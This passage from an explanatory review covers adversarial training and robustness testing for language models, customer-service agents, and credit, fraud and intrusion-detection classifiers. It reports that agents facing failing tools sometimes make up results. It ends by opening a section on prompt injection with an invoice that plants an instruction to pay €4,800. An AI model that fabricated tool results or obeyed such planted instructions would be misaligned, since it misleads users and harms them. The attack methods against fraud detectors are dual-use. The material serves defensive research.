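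Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether a question has to fool the model to be useful for training. They compared training on questions that fooled BERT with training on a random sample of all the questions the same workers wrote while trying to fool it. The random sample usually produced the better model. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, RoBERTa scored 65.4% with the random sample and 60.0% with only the questions that fooled BERT. A company that trains only on the errors in its logs could likewise end up with a worse model. Keeping the old training data also helps. On the original test, BERT scored 73.3% before the experiment, 34.5% after training only on questions that had fooled it, and 72.2% after training on those questions and the old data.

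One round of attacks may not be enough to show the benefit. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty rounds on the inference task. They limited the cost by using only ten paragraphs from old books. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third attacked a model that the researchers updated after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. For the test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote about 1,000 statements covering many kinds of reasoning, without checking whether the statements fooled a model.

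For the first four rounds, ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. After twenty rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model was clearly ahead, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. People scored 93.2%. Workers facing an improving model had to write longer and more varied statements, which gave fewer accidental clues to the label. A model that saw only the statement, without the paragraph, guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time for ordinary statements and 69.7% for these. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Checkers also rejected 37% of the adversarial statements and 30% of the ordinary ones, so wrong or disputed labels are a problem here as well.

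Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead measured how long a person takes to find a failure in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model continued short story excerpts, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors first attacked the classifier by hand. A language model then paraphrased their successful attacks, and in the last round the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After training on all these examples, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

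Adversarial training didn't worsen performance on ordinary data. In a random sample of 100,033 story excerpts and continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained injuries, and each blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. That is acceptable when a language model can write another continuation, but a bank could hardly block a quarter of its legitimate payments. When the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they used different methods. The doubled search time therefore applies only to the contractors and their methods, and a more skilled attacker might do much better.

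### Why the three experiments reached different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Kaushik and colleagues looked for gains on unrelated collections of questions, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested their models on new statements about the ten paragraphs used in training. Adversarial data also gave no advantage on the two outside tests that Wallace and colleagues tried. Ordinary data led in their first four rounds, which agrees with the single round that Kaushik and colleagues ran. Ziegler and colleagues tested against the kinds of attack they had trained on, and adversarial data helped in the other two studies too when the test resembled the training data.

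The two studies also used different proportions of ordinary data. Adversarial examples made up about 11% of the final training set in the story experiment, so the classifier still saw plenty of ordinary text. In the question-answering study, the worst results came from training on adversarial questions alone.

A company whose support model works from one returns policy and one product catalogue is probably closest to the situation Wallace and colleagues studied. It can attack the model repeatedly within a narrow subject and has little need for the gains to carry over to biomedical questions. It should still expect little benefit from the first few rounds. All three studies used models that are tiny by current standards (the story classifier had 304 million parameters), so the size of the gains may not carry over to newer models.

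### Training for the worst-served group

Companies can also change how much existing cases count in training. A model with good average results may do badly for a small group of customers, because their errors barely affect the average. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

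min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ again stands for the model's parameters, g is one of the groups the developer has defined, and L_g is the average loss over that group's training cases. The formula has the same form as the one for adversarial training, but the maximum is over groups of customers instead of changes to an input.

Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants have salaries and 10% are self-employed, and the lender must choose between two credit models.

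| | Loss, salaried | Loss, self-employed | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.274 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects model A because its average loss is slightly lower, while group DRO selects model B, which halves the loss for self-employed applicants and raises it a little for everyone else.

One way to train for this goal is to keep a weight for each group, multiply it by e raised to the power of the group's loss, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and have model A's losses, the self-employed group's weight rises to about 0.65 after one step. Later updates then weight that group more heavily until its loss falls.

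Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO fails in large neural networks without further precautions. Such a network can fit every training case perfectly, so the training loss is close to zero for all groups and there is no worst group to concentrate on. The differences between groups appear only on new cases. With early stopping or a stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy remained high. However, the developer has to name the groups in advance, so the method does not protect a group that nobody thought of. The labelling problem described earlier also affects it, because a group with unreliable labels will have a high loss and gain extra weight.

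### Simulated customers, policies and tools

An agent's mistake may matter only several steps later, after the agent has changed a booking or issued a refund. A simulation lets developers create such situations without involving real customers. Many studies build on τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model plays an airline or shop customer with a goal and some constraints. The agent talks to this customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and must follow the company's written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and gives a score of 1 or 0.

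The same arrangement can train an agent through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Designers can make the simulated customers harder to serve in several ways. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the customer can also take actions, like someone following instructions from telephone support. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that another variant, τ-Trait, makes customers impatient. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated customers who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. They still provide everything the agent needs to finish the task, so a failure isn't simply due to missing information. Leading agents did significantly worse with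 them than with cooperative customers.

For training, each difficult case also needs a correct response. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains the simulated customer, requires a false claim to contradict a fact in the company's records and an impossible request to conflict with a stated policy. A third of its examples call for no special behaviour from the customer. An agent's training probably needs a similar share of ordinary customers, or the agent may learn to distrust everyone. Conflicting policies are harder to handle. If a promotion promises a refund that the returns policy forbids, a manager must decide which rule applies before there is a correct response to train on.

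Tools can also fail in different ways. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several benchmarks that cause failures on purpose, including ToolMaze, which combines explicit and implicit failures with temporary and permanent ones. An agent should retry after a temporary failure, but find another route or tell the customer after a permanent one. In AgentChaos, which disrupts the connection between an agent and its language model, the share of tasks completed at the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents may repeat a failing call, lose track of the goal or make up a result. Made-up results are the most dangerous for a business because nobody knows that anything went wrong.

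### What training in simulation has achieved

A low benchmark score is a reason to train a model, but it doesn't show that training works. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of sales and customer-service work, reported that the best agents as of May 2025 succeeded on about 58% of single requests and 35% of longer conversations. Newer models may well do better. Telling those agents to protect confidential data made them more cautious but often worse at the task, so a training programme would have to measure both caution and task performance.

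Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained an agent in a simulated business and then tested it on work that was not in its training. They work at Surge AI, which built the simulation, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. Corecraft is a fictional seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. Its data include conflicting timestamps, missing entries and search results that stop at a limit without warning. When GPT-5.2, which had no training in Corecraft, had to find all of November's orders for a product, it received ten results, the most the tool could return, and treated them as the full list.

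The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a language model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times. A second language model compared each final response with criteria that human experts had written, and training favoured the attempts that met more of them. The researchers measured the results after one pass through the tasks.

| Test | Relation to the training | Before | After |
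|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 150 held-out tasks | Same company, new tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| τ²-bench, retail | Different shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Many kinds of software | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL, parallel calls | Several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The number of tasks the agent completed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. Mehta and colleagues suggest that Corecraft's realism caused the gains, but they can't show this because they trained only one model and didn't compare Corecraft with a simpler simulation. Any extra practice with tools might have helped. A repeat by a team with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

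Other studies differ in what they count as new tasks. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) trains on τ-bench and tests on τ²-bench. It describes the test tasks as unseen, although they come from an updated version of the same benchmark. *EnvFactory* (2026) separates training and testing more widely by training on 85 synthetic environments, in areas such as finance and travel, and testing on existing benchmarks. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, from a university and a social-media company, reports gains of up to 17.4% on τ-bench and τ²-bench, in addition to the smaller gain described earlier.

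*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, 2025) reports the largest improvement in recovering from tool failures. The agent trained on more than 50,000 runs in which a tool failed and the agent recovered. Its recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%, and it kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools it hadn't seen. Training doesn't account for all of the improvement, because when a tool fails in use, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the matching remedy.

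Training in a simulation can even work better than training with the software it imitates. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks, using either the real programs or a language model that imitated them. On tasks involving two applications, the model scored 64.7 after simulated training and 60.8 after training with the real programs. With three applications, the scores were 34.5 and 28.6. This is probably because the real programs returned short, fixed error messages, while the simulation explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Both versions of the model were trained for the same office benchmark, so the comparison is weak evidence about unfamiliar workflows.

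### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated customers with people. On 165 τ-bench tasks, 451 participants played the customer with the same agent that 31 simulated customers had faced. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with some of them.

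About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, and 15% contained polite language, compared with 49%. Simulated customers also tended to give names, order numbers and dates together, while people waited for the agent to ask for them. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers more often suggested another approach. An agent trained with simulated customers therefore gets little practice at asking for missing details or dealing with anger. However, the participants were also playing a role, and most were English speakers in the United States, so a company's real customers may behave differently from both groups.

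Making simulated customers more realistic isn't easy. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with real people, but apparently because the models played their roles badly. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. A simulated customer told to be impatient may therefore be difficult in ways that real customers aren't. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) adds that an agent's results depend on which model plays the customer, and that simulated users show demographic biases. Training with several different simulators should reduce the dependence on any one model, though all of them could share the same blind spots.

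The score that guides training can also be wrong. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partly successful. The participants may be wrong in some of these cases, since a satisfied customer doesn't always know whether the agent broke company policy. But a score of 0 or 1 also doesn't show whether the agent completed a request or correctly refused it, and it gives no credit for doing most of the job. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks. They also suggest using one set of human conversations to improve the simulated customers and a different set of people and tasks to check them.

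## Hardening credit, fraud and intrusion-detection models

Credit, fraud and intrusion-detection models work on records with named fields, such as the size of a loan or the number of bytes in a network connection. Developers can compute attacks on these models, as they do for image models, but the fields limit the possible changes in ways that pixels don't. Some fields hold only categories or whole numbers, many have a fixed range, and some depend on one another. There are also fields that an attacker can't change.

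The small fraud model from earlier had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 on the amount of a payment, the age of the account and the number of recent payments, and it gave a thief's payment a score of 0.6. A thief who could move all three inputs by 0.2 brought the score below zero. In reality, a thief can choose the amount but can't make the account older or erase payments from the past hour. Lowering only the amount by 0.2 takes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 off the score. That leaves 0.2, which is above zero, so the model still flags the payment.

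The choice of threat model also affects what the model learns. Training against the full attack assumes that the thief can lower the score by 0.4 through the amount, 0.2 through the age of the account and 0.1 through the number of payments. But the thief can't fake the account's age or the number of payments, which together make up three-sevenths of the resulting penalty. A model that stops using this evidence catches less fraud and is no better protected against attack.

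Dependencies between fields cause a different problem. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, check altered loan records against the formula for a monthly instalment,

instalment = a · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where a is the amount of the loan, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. At 1% a month, a loan of $10,000 over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. An attack designed for images might lower the instalment to $300 and leave the other fields alone. The altered record might fool the model, but no such loan exists, and a simple check would reject it.

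Many fraud and credit models also consist of decision trees. XGBoost, a common type, adds up the results of many trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds $40,000. Raising an income from $35,000 to $36,000 leaves the score unchanged unless a tree has a threshold between those amounts. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose which changes to make. An attacker can instead try many changes and watch the model's output, or compute an attack on a neural network that does the same task, which may also fool the trees.

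### Attacks that keep a record valid

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combine a fast gradient method with a slower search. They first write down the rules for a valid record: which fields the attacker can't change, the range of each field, the type of value it holds, and how the fields relate to one another. The gradient stage, called CAPGD, is a version of PGD that tries to maximise

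ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω).

Here ℓ is the loss on the model's output h(x), and each penalty measures how far the record is from satisfying a rule ω. If a record shows 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total, the penalty for that rule might be 2. After each step, the program recalculates any field that a formula determines, such as the instalment. It halves its step size when progress stalls. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, to reduce the risk of getting stuck among invalid records.

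If the gradient stage fails, a search called MOEVA takes over. It keeps a set of altered records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that fool the model with small changes and few broken rules. MOEVA needs no gradient, so it also works on tree models.

An earlier gradient attack that respected the same rules made these models look safe because it didn't lower the accuracy of any of five neural networks on Lending Club loans. CAPGD cut one network's accuracy on those loans from 68.3% to 0.2%, and the full attack cut it to zero. On records of network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers, CAPGD had no effect, but the search cut one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero and left two others at 94.0% and 40.8%. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds to 200, both fell below 40%. With 1,000 rounds both fell to zero, so a high robust accuracy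 may mean only that the tester stopped the attack too soon.

In *TabularBench*, the same three researchers used this attack to compare more than 200 models in a public benchmark (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). The benchmark covers loans, phishing pages, botnets, malware and survival in intensive care. The table gives results for five types of neural network on two of these tasks. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on unaltered records and the second is accuracy under attack. Both figures count only risky loans and phishing pages, the cases that a company wants to catch.

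| Network | Loans, ordinary training | Loans, adversarial training | Phishing, ordinary training | Phishing, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% / 7.9% | 73.9% / 70.3% | 93.6% / 8.9% | 93.9% / 56.7% |
| RLN | 68.3% / 0.0% | 69.5% / 63.0% | 94.4% / 10.8% | 95.2% / 56.2% |
| VIME | 67.0% / 2.4% | 65.5% / 10.4% | 92.5% / 49.5% | 93.4% / 69.8% |
| STG | 66.4% / 53.6% | 15.6% / 12.1% | 93.3% / 58.0% | 94.3% / 90.0% |
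| TabNet | 67.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 93.4% / 11.0% | 99.5% / 91.8% |

The five networks did about equally well on unaltered loans, so a lender could not have predicted from those results which one would resist an attack. Adversarial training then worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN on loans, barely helped VIME, and ruined the other two. After training, TabNet approved every risky loan. These figures don't include false alarms, so they wouldn't reveal a model that flagged too much. TabNet scored 99.5% on phishing pages, but a model that flagged every page would score 100%. A company would have to check how many legitimate pages the hardened model blocks before believing the improvement.

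Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic records to the training data. In 16 of 20 pairings of network and task, at least one kind of synthetic data improved robustness when combined with adversarial training. The simplest method, which mixes half the fields of one record with half the fields of another from the same class, worked best in seven of the 20, more often than any of the elaborate generators. For networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules had no relation to robustness to attacks that obeyed them, so testing with unrestricted attacks gave poor guidance.

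### Whether the training attacks have to be realistic

Realistic attacks take longer to compute than unrealistic ones, and someone has to write down the rules they must follow. A company could avoid this work if training on unrealistic attacks also protected its models against realistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. For each task, they hardened some models on unrealistic attacks and others on the same number of realistic ones, then tested all the models against realistic attacks.

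The difference in running time was largest for malware. PGD, which changes the numbers that describe a program, took 0.002 seconds per example, while a realistic attack, which modifies the program file itself, took 45.3 seconds. Generating 10,000 examples would therefore take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with the realistic attack, unless the company runs many copies at once. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack took only about eight times as long as PGD.

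In the botnet task, training on unrealistic attacks protected the model effectively against realistic ones. It gave only limited protection in the text task and was no real use in the malware task. Generating more unrealistic examples didn't change these results.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing where the two kinds of attack move a record. One measure is the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the small fraud model, the unrestricted attack moves the three inputs by (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) and the realistic one by (−0.2, 0, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The other measure, which they call aggressiveness, is

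D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ),

the distance from the original record x to the altered record x̂, divided by the distance from x to the nearest real record that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. Unrealistic attacks were useful for training when they moved records in similar directions to the realistic attacks and about as far. The malware attacks went in different directions, and the unrealistic ones made much smaller changes.

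Companies can therefore start by computing a small number of realistic attacks and comparing them with the crude ones, then produce more of the realistic ones only if the two kinds differ a lot. However, the evidence is old and covers only three tasks, so this comparison can suggest what might work but can't replace testing the hardened model.

In TabularBench's malware tests, by contrast, all five networks kept 93 to 97% accuracy under attack without any adversarial training, but this may only mean that the attack faced a hard search problem. It changed a list of 24,222 numbers describing each program, and most of those numbers were involved in every rule. An attacker who edits the program file directly doesn't have to search that list.

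### Which training helps against which attack

Fraudsters won't necessarily use the attack that a lender trained against. Niewzwaag and colleagues therefore tested every combination of training and test attack on their Lending Club data, using logistic regression, a standard neural network and the transformer described earlier. The attacks could change the loan's purpose and the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, postcode, balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, and share of available credit in use.

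FGSM and PGD, the one-step and multi-step gradient attacks, could move a field by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepFool searched for the smallest change that would get a defaulter approved. Random corruption set numeric fields to their lowest or highest value and swapped one category for another. The researchers trained six versions of each model: one on unaltered applications, one on each attack, and one on a mixture of all four. Altered applications made up 20% of the training data for the hardened versions. The researchers tested each version on unaltered applications and on each of the four attacks, which gave 90 results.

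The table shows the percentage of defaulting loans that each version caught. The FGSM results were within 1.5 points of the PGD results, so they have no separate column. The column for repaid loans shows how many good customers the model would have approved on unaltered data.

| Model | Training | Repaid loans approved | Defaults caught, unaltered | PGD | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
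| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 83.9 | 75.8 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| | FGSM | 86.0 | 71.0 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| | PGD | 83.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 76.8 | 72.2 |
| | DeepFool | 82.6 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| | Random corruption | 84.2 | 75.3 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 72.9 |
| | Mixed | 83.8 | 74.6 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 82.5 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| | FGSM | 88.8 | 68.4 | 85.4 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
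| | PGD | 86.5 | 71.3 | 88.8 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| | DeepFool | 81.0 | 78.7 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| | Random corruption | 83.4 | 75.8 | 66.5 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| | Mixed | 86.2 | 71.9 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 84.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 |
| | FGSM | 88.6 | 68.4 | 94.5 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| | PGD | 84.9 | 73.9 | 94.3 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| | DeepFool | 86.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
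| | Random corruption | 86.1 | 72.5 | 62.5 | 46.7 | 70.3 |
| | Mixed | 84.3 | 75.0 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 |

These percentages partly depend on how strict each model is, but the researchers' main measure, ROC AUC, does not. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen repaid loan a better score than a randomly chosen defaulting one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Training on FGSM attacks raised the AUC under those attacks from 0.862 to 0.947 for logistic regression, from 0.873 to 0.952 for the neural network and from 0.868 to 0.980 for the transformer. Models trained on either FGSM or PGD did about as well against the other attack.

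This protection didn't extend to random corruption. On corrupted applications, models with ordinary training had AUCs of 0.855 to 0.864, and those trained on FGSM or PGD had AUCs of 0.852 to 0.861. Training on random corruption raised the transformer's AUC on these applications to 0.879, but made the model slightly worse against the other three attacks.

Mixed training gave the transformer the best balance. Its AUC was 0.979 under FGSM and PGD, 0.917 under DeepFool and 0.875 under random corruption. On unaltered applications it was 0.903, almost the same as the ordinary version's 0.905. The neural network also improved on all four attacks, though by less. Mixed training slightly lowered logistic regression's AUC under random corruption, from 0.861 to 0.858.

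On unaltered applications, FGSM training raised the transformer's accuracy from 0.824 to 0.846 by making the model more lenient. The hardened model approved 88.6% of the loans that borrowers repaid, up from 84.0%, but caught only 68.4% of the defaults, down from 75.9%. Accuracy still rose because about four in five borrowers repaid. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.905 to 0.901, so the model had become no better at telling good loans from bad.

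### Why some of the gains are too good

The transformer trained on FGSM examples caught 68.4% of defaulters who told the truth and 94.5% of those whose applications PGD had altered. If these results held in practice, a defaulter would be more likely to escape detection by telling the truth. A proper worst-case attack can never raise the detection rate, because the attacker can always choose to change nothing.

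Part of the explanation is that the gradient attacks and DeepFool seem to have altered only defaulters' applications, since each model approved exactly the same share of repaid loans in those tests as it did on unaltered data. A model could therefore identify defaulters by recognising the alteration. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that FGSM and PGD shift fields by a fixed amount, which the trained model learns to recognise. Some people who repay their loans must exaggerate their incomes too, so a lender that relied on this pattern would reject good customers. A fairer test would alter both groups' applications in the same way.

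Another problem is that the researchers probably didn't recompute the test attacks for the hardened logistic regression model. In a linear model, an FGSM step towards approval always moves the score towards approval, so an attack computed on the model under test could only lower the share of defaulters caught. Instead, the share rose from 71.0% to 86.8% after FGSM training. The researchers most likely computed the attacks on a different model, probably the one with ordinary training. If so, the attacks were static, and an attacker who adapted to the hardened model might do much better.

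Repeating the experiment on loans from Prosper, another American lender, gave a similar but starker result. The neural network trained on PGD had an AUC of 0.703 on unaltered applications but 0.822 on those altered by PGD. It is unlikely to have learned that much about who repays from a few altered fields. The DeepFool results for the transformer on Lending Club data are easier to believe. Training on DeepFool raised the share of defaulters caught under that attack from 50.5% to 70.7%, slightly below the 72.2% caught on unaltered applications. DeepFool makes small changes of varying size, which should leave less of a pattern for the model to recognise.

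Random corruption is a poor imitation of a dishonest applicant. Someone who wants a loan has no reason to set their income to the lowest value in the data, and about half of all random changes to a field would hurt their chances. In the tests, corruption made the ordinary models predict more defaults, while FGSM and PGD made them predict fewer. Random corruption better represents a faulty data import or a clerk's carelessness, which lenders have good reason to prepare for. Training on gradient attacks protected only weakly against random corruption, but that is little evidence about whether it would stop applicants who lie in ways those attacks don't imitate.

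The gradient attacks may be unrealistically large as well. Incomes in the Lending Club data went up to $8.7 million before the researchers removed extreme values. They don't give their cut-off, but even if it was $1 million, a change of 0.1 would add $100,000 to an applicant's income, when the median was $64,000. The attacks could also raise income without lowering the ratio of debt to income, although a higher income should reduce that ratio. A more plausible lie would be to round up a salary or leave out a debt, as the European bank's loan officers did.

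### How the test changes the ranking of fraud models

Zeng and colleagues built the dependencies between fields into the attack and measured how much the results changed. FraudBench uses four public data sets, which cover ordinary card payments, online payments, simulated card payments and Lending Club loans. The three models are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of a neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression. The main attack is CAPGD with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations for numeric fields. If incomes varied as much as in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data, this would be about $6,000 a year, a believable exaggeration.

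The researchers ran the attack on the neural network in four ways. They first let it change anything, then counted the results again without the invalid records. In the third version they repaired the record after every step, and in the fourth they also froze the fields that an attacker can't change. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs.

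| Test method | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted attack, invalid records discarded | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair after each step, fixed fields frozen | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

A lender that ran an ordinary attack and filtered out impossible loans would have found about four successful attacks and concluded that its model was safe. An attacker who followed the instalment formula from the start would have found more than 2,800. Freezing fields doesn't seem to have reduced the number of decisions this attacker could alter. In the test with repair alone, 73.2% of the altered decisions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 altered decisions in total. That is almost the same number as with fields frozen, but freezing kept all the records valid. For online payments, freezing removed most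 of the danger, because the model relied heavily on fields that a thief can't change.

The test method also changed which model looked best. For this comparison, the researchers used Square Attack, which needs only a model's outputs and so works on tree-based models. They scored models by PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks fraud above honest cases and suits data in which fraud is rare. A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of fraud in the data.

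| Data | Best model, unrestricted attack | Best model, invalid records discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | XGBoost | XGBoost |
| Online payments | Neural network | XGBoost |
| Loans | XGBoost | Ensemble |
| Simulated card payments | XGBoost | XGBoost |

On online payments, the order reversed after filtering. The neural network scored 0.109 and XGBoost 0.037 under the unrestricted attack, but they scored 0.432 and 0.548 after filtering. Neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a model, because the unrestricted attack includes impossible payments and the filtered scores are close to those with no attack. Under CAPGD, for example, the neural network's filtered score was 0.433, the same as its score on unaltered data. A bank would most want to compare the models under attacks that follow the rules from the start, but the researchers report no such test for XGBoost.

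The researchers used the strictest version of the test to compare defences. Adversarial training raised the network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans. That is a large gain, since the undefended network scored only 0.308 with no attack and a random ranking would score about 0.20. Adversarial training also raised the score from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated payments, but these gains are not much larger than the variation between runs. It didn't help on ordinary card payments, where the fields are anonymous and the researchers could not define any rules.

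Clipping unusually large or small values, a simple form of input checking, made no difference on loans and lowered the score on the other three data sets. This is unsurprising, because an attack with a small budget can work without unusual values. The ensemble did best on ordinary card payments but scored only 0.030 on online payments and 0.093 on simulated ones. Averaging several models therefore doesn't guarantee safety if an attacker can mislead enough of them.

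### Intrusion detection

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested 15 intrusion detectors on summaries of network connections, including 20 types of malicious traffic. Alatawi computed eight kinds of attack on one neural network, then tried the same altered records on all the detectors. The attack success rate is the share of altered malicious records that a detector labelled as normal.

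The average attack success rate fell from 0.56 before adversarial training to 0.25 afterwards. The paper gives this as a reduction of 44.46%, but it is about 55%. The stated figure is close to the share of the original success rate that remained (0.25 / 0.56, or about 45%). The abstract and conclusion also give a different starting rate, 0.41.

The paper's other results support the figure of 0.56. On average, the ordinary detectors caught 87% of the 230,879 unaltered malicious records in the test, or about 201,000. When Alatawi added 205,224 altered records, the detectors caught 67% of the combined set, or about 292,000. The difference, about 91,000, is about 44% of the altered records, so roughly 56% of them went undetected.

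The ordinary detectors labelled each record "normal" or "attack", while the hardened ones could also choose "adversarial". Any label except "normal" counted as a success for the defender. A hardened detector could therefore do well by recognising the marks that the attack software leaves, without getting better at recognising intrusions. Those marks were distinctive enough for a separate classifier to identify, with 97% accuracy, which of the eight methods had altered a record, and it was almost perfect on four of them. All eight methods appeared in training, so the study did not test the detectors on an unfamiliar one.

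Success rates for individual attack methods differed widely from the average. After adversarial training, FGSM succeeded 3% of the time and PGD 5%, but two other methods still succeeded 44% and 39% of the time. When ordinary detectors were combined without adversarial training, PGD succeeded up to 98% of the time, although the same combination cut the success rate of one of the other two methods to 9%. The best defence was an adversarially trained ensemble of LightGBM models, which are built from decision trees. It cut average attack success to 3%, and only one method succeeded against it.

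Some of that advantage probably came from LightGBM itself. With ordinary training, it caught 98% of unaltered malicious records and 87% of the combined set. The calculation above gives an attack success rate of about 25%, the same as the average for the hardened detectors. A company that uses one of the weaker detectors might gain as much from switching to a better model as from adversarial training, and it could do both.

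Alatawi altered the numbers in the connection records but didn't check whether an attacker could send traffic that produced the altered values. The attacks were also static. A company would need to know the false-alarm rate before using any of these defences. The test set had about 1.04 million normal records, so flagging even 1% of them would create more than 10,000 alerts.

### Honest applicants who change their behaviour

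Adversarial training keeps the old label on an altered record, which is a mistake when the change makes the applicant a better credit risk. For example, Niewzwaag and colleagues let attackers change fields including the balance on revolving credit and the share of available credit in use. An applicant can improve both of these by paying off a credit card.

Suppose a lender rejects 100 people, each with a 30% chance of defaulting, and all of them then halve their card balances. Fifty use savings, which lowers their risk to 10%. The other fifty move the debt to a lender that doesn't report it, so their risk stays at 30%. The average risk in the group is now 20%. An ordinary model that has learned to associate low balances with low risk might predict 10% for everyone, and the lender might lose money on the second fifty. A model trained to keep the old label would predict 30% for everyone, and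 the lender would turn away people who did what it wanted.

Neither model can separate the two groups using only the new balance. The lender needs information that is harder to fake, such as the average balance over the past year or a record of where the repayment came from. It could also approve a small random sample of applicants whose figures have recently improved and record who repays. Some of those loans would go bad, but the lender would get real labels for such applicants and would no longer have to assume that they were all lying or all telling the truth.

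## Teaching language-model agents to ignore planted instructions

An office manager asks an agent that can read files and make payments to summarise the month's invoices. One invoice contains an extra line with an instruction to send €4,800 to a bank account at once. The agent should finish the summary without making the payment.

### Why an invoice can act as a request

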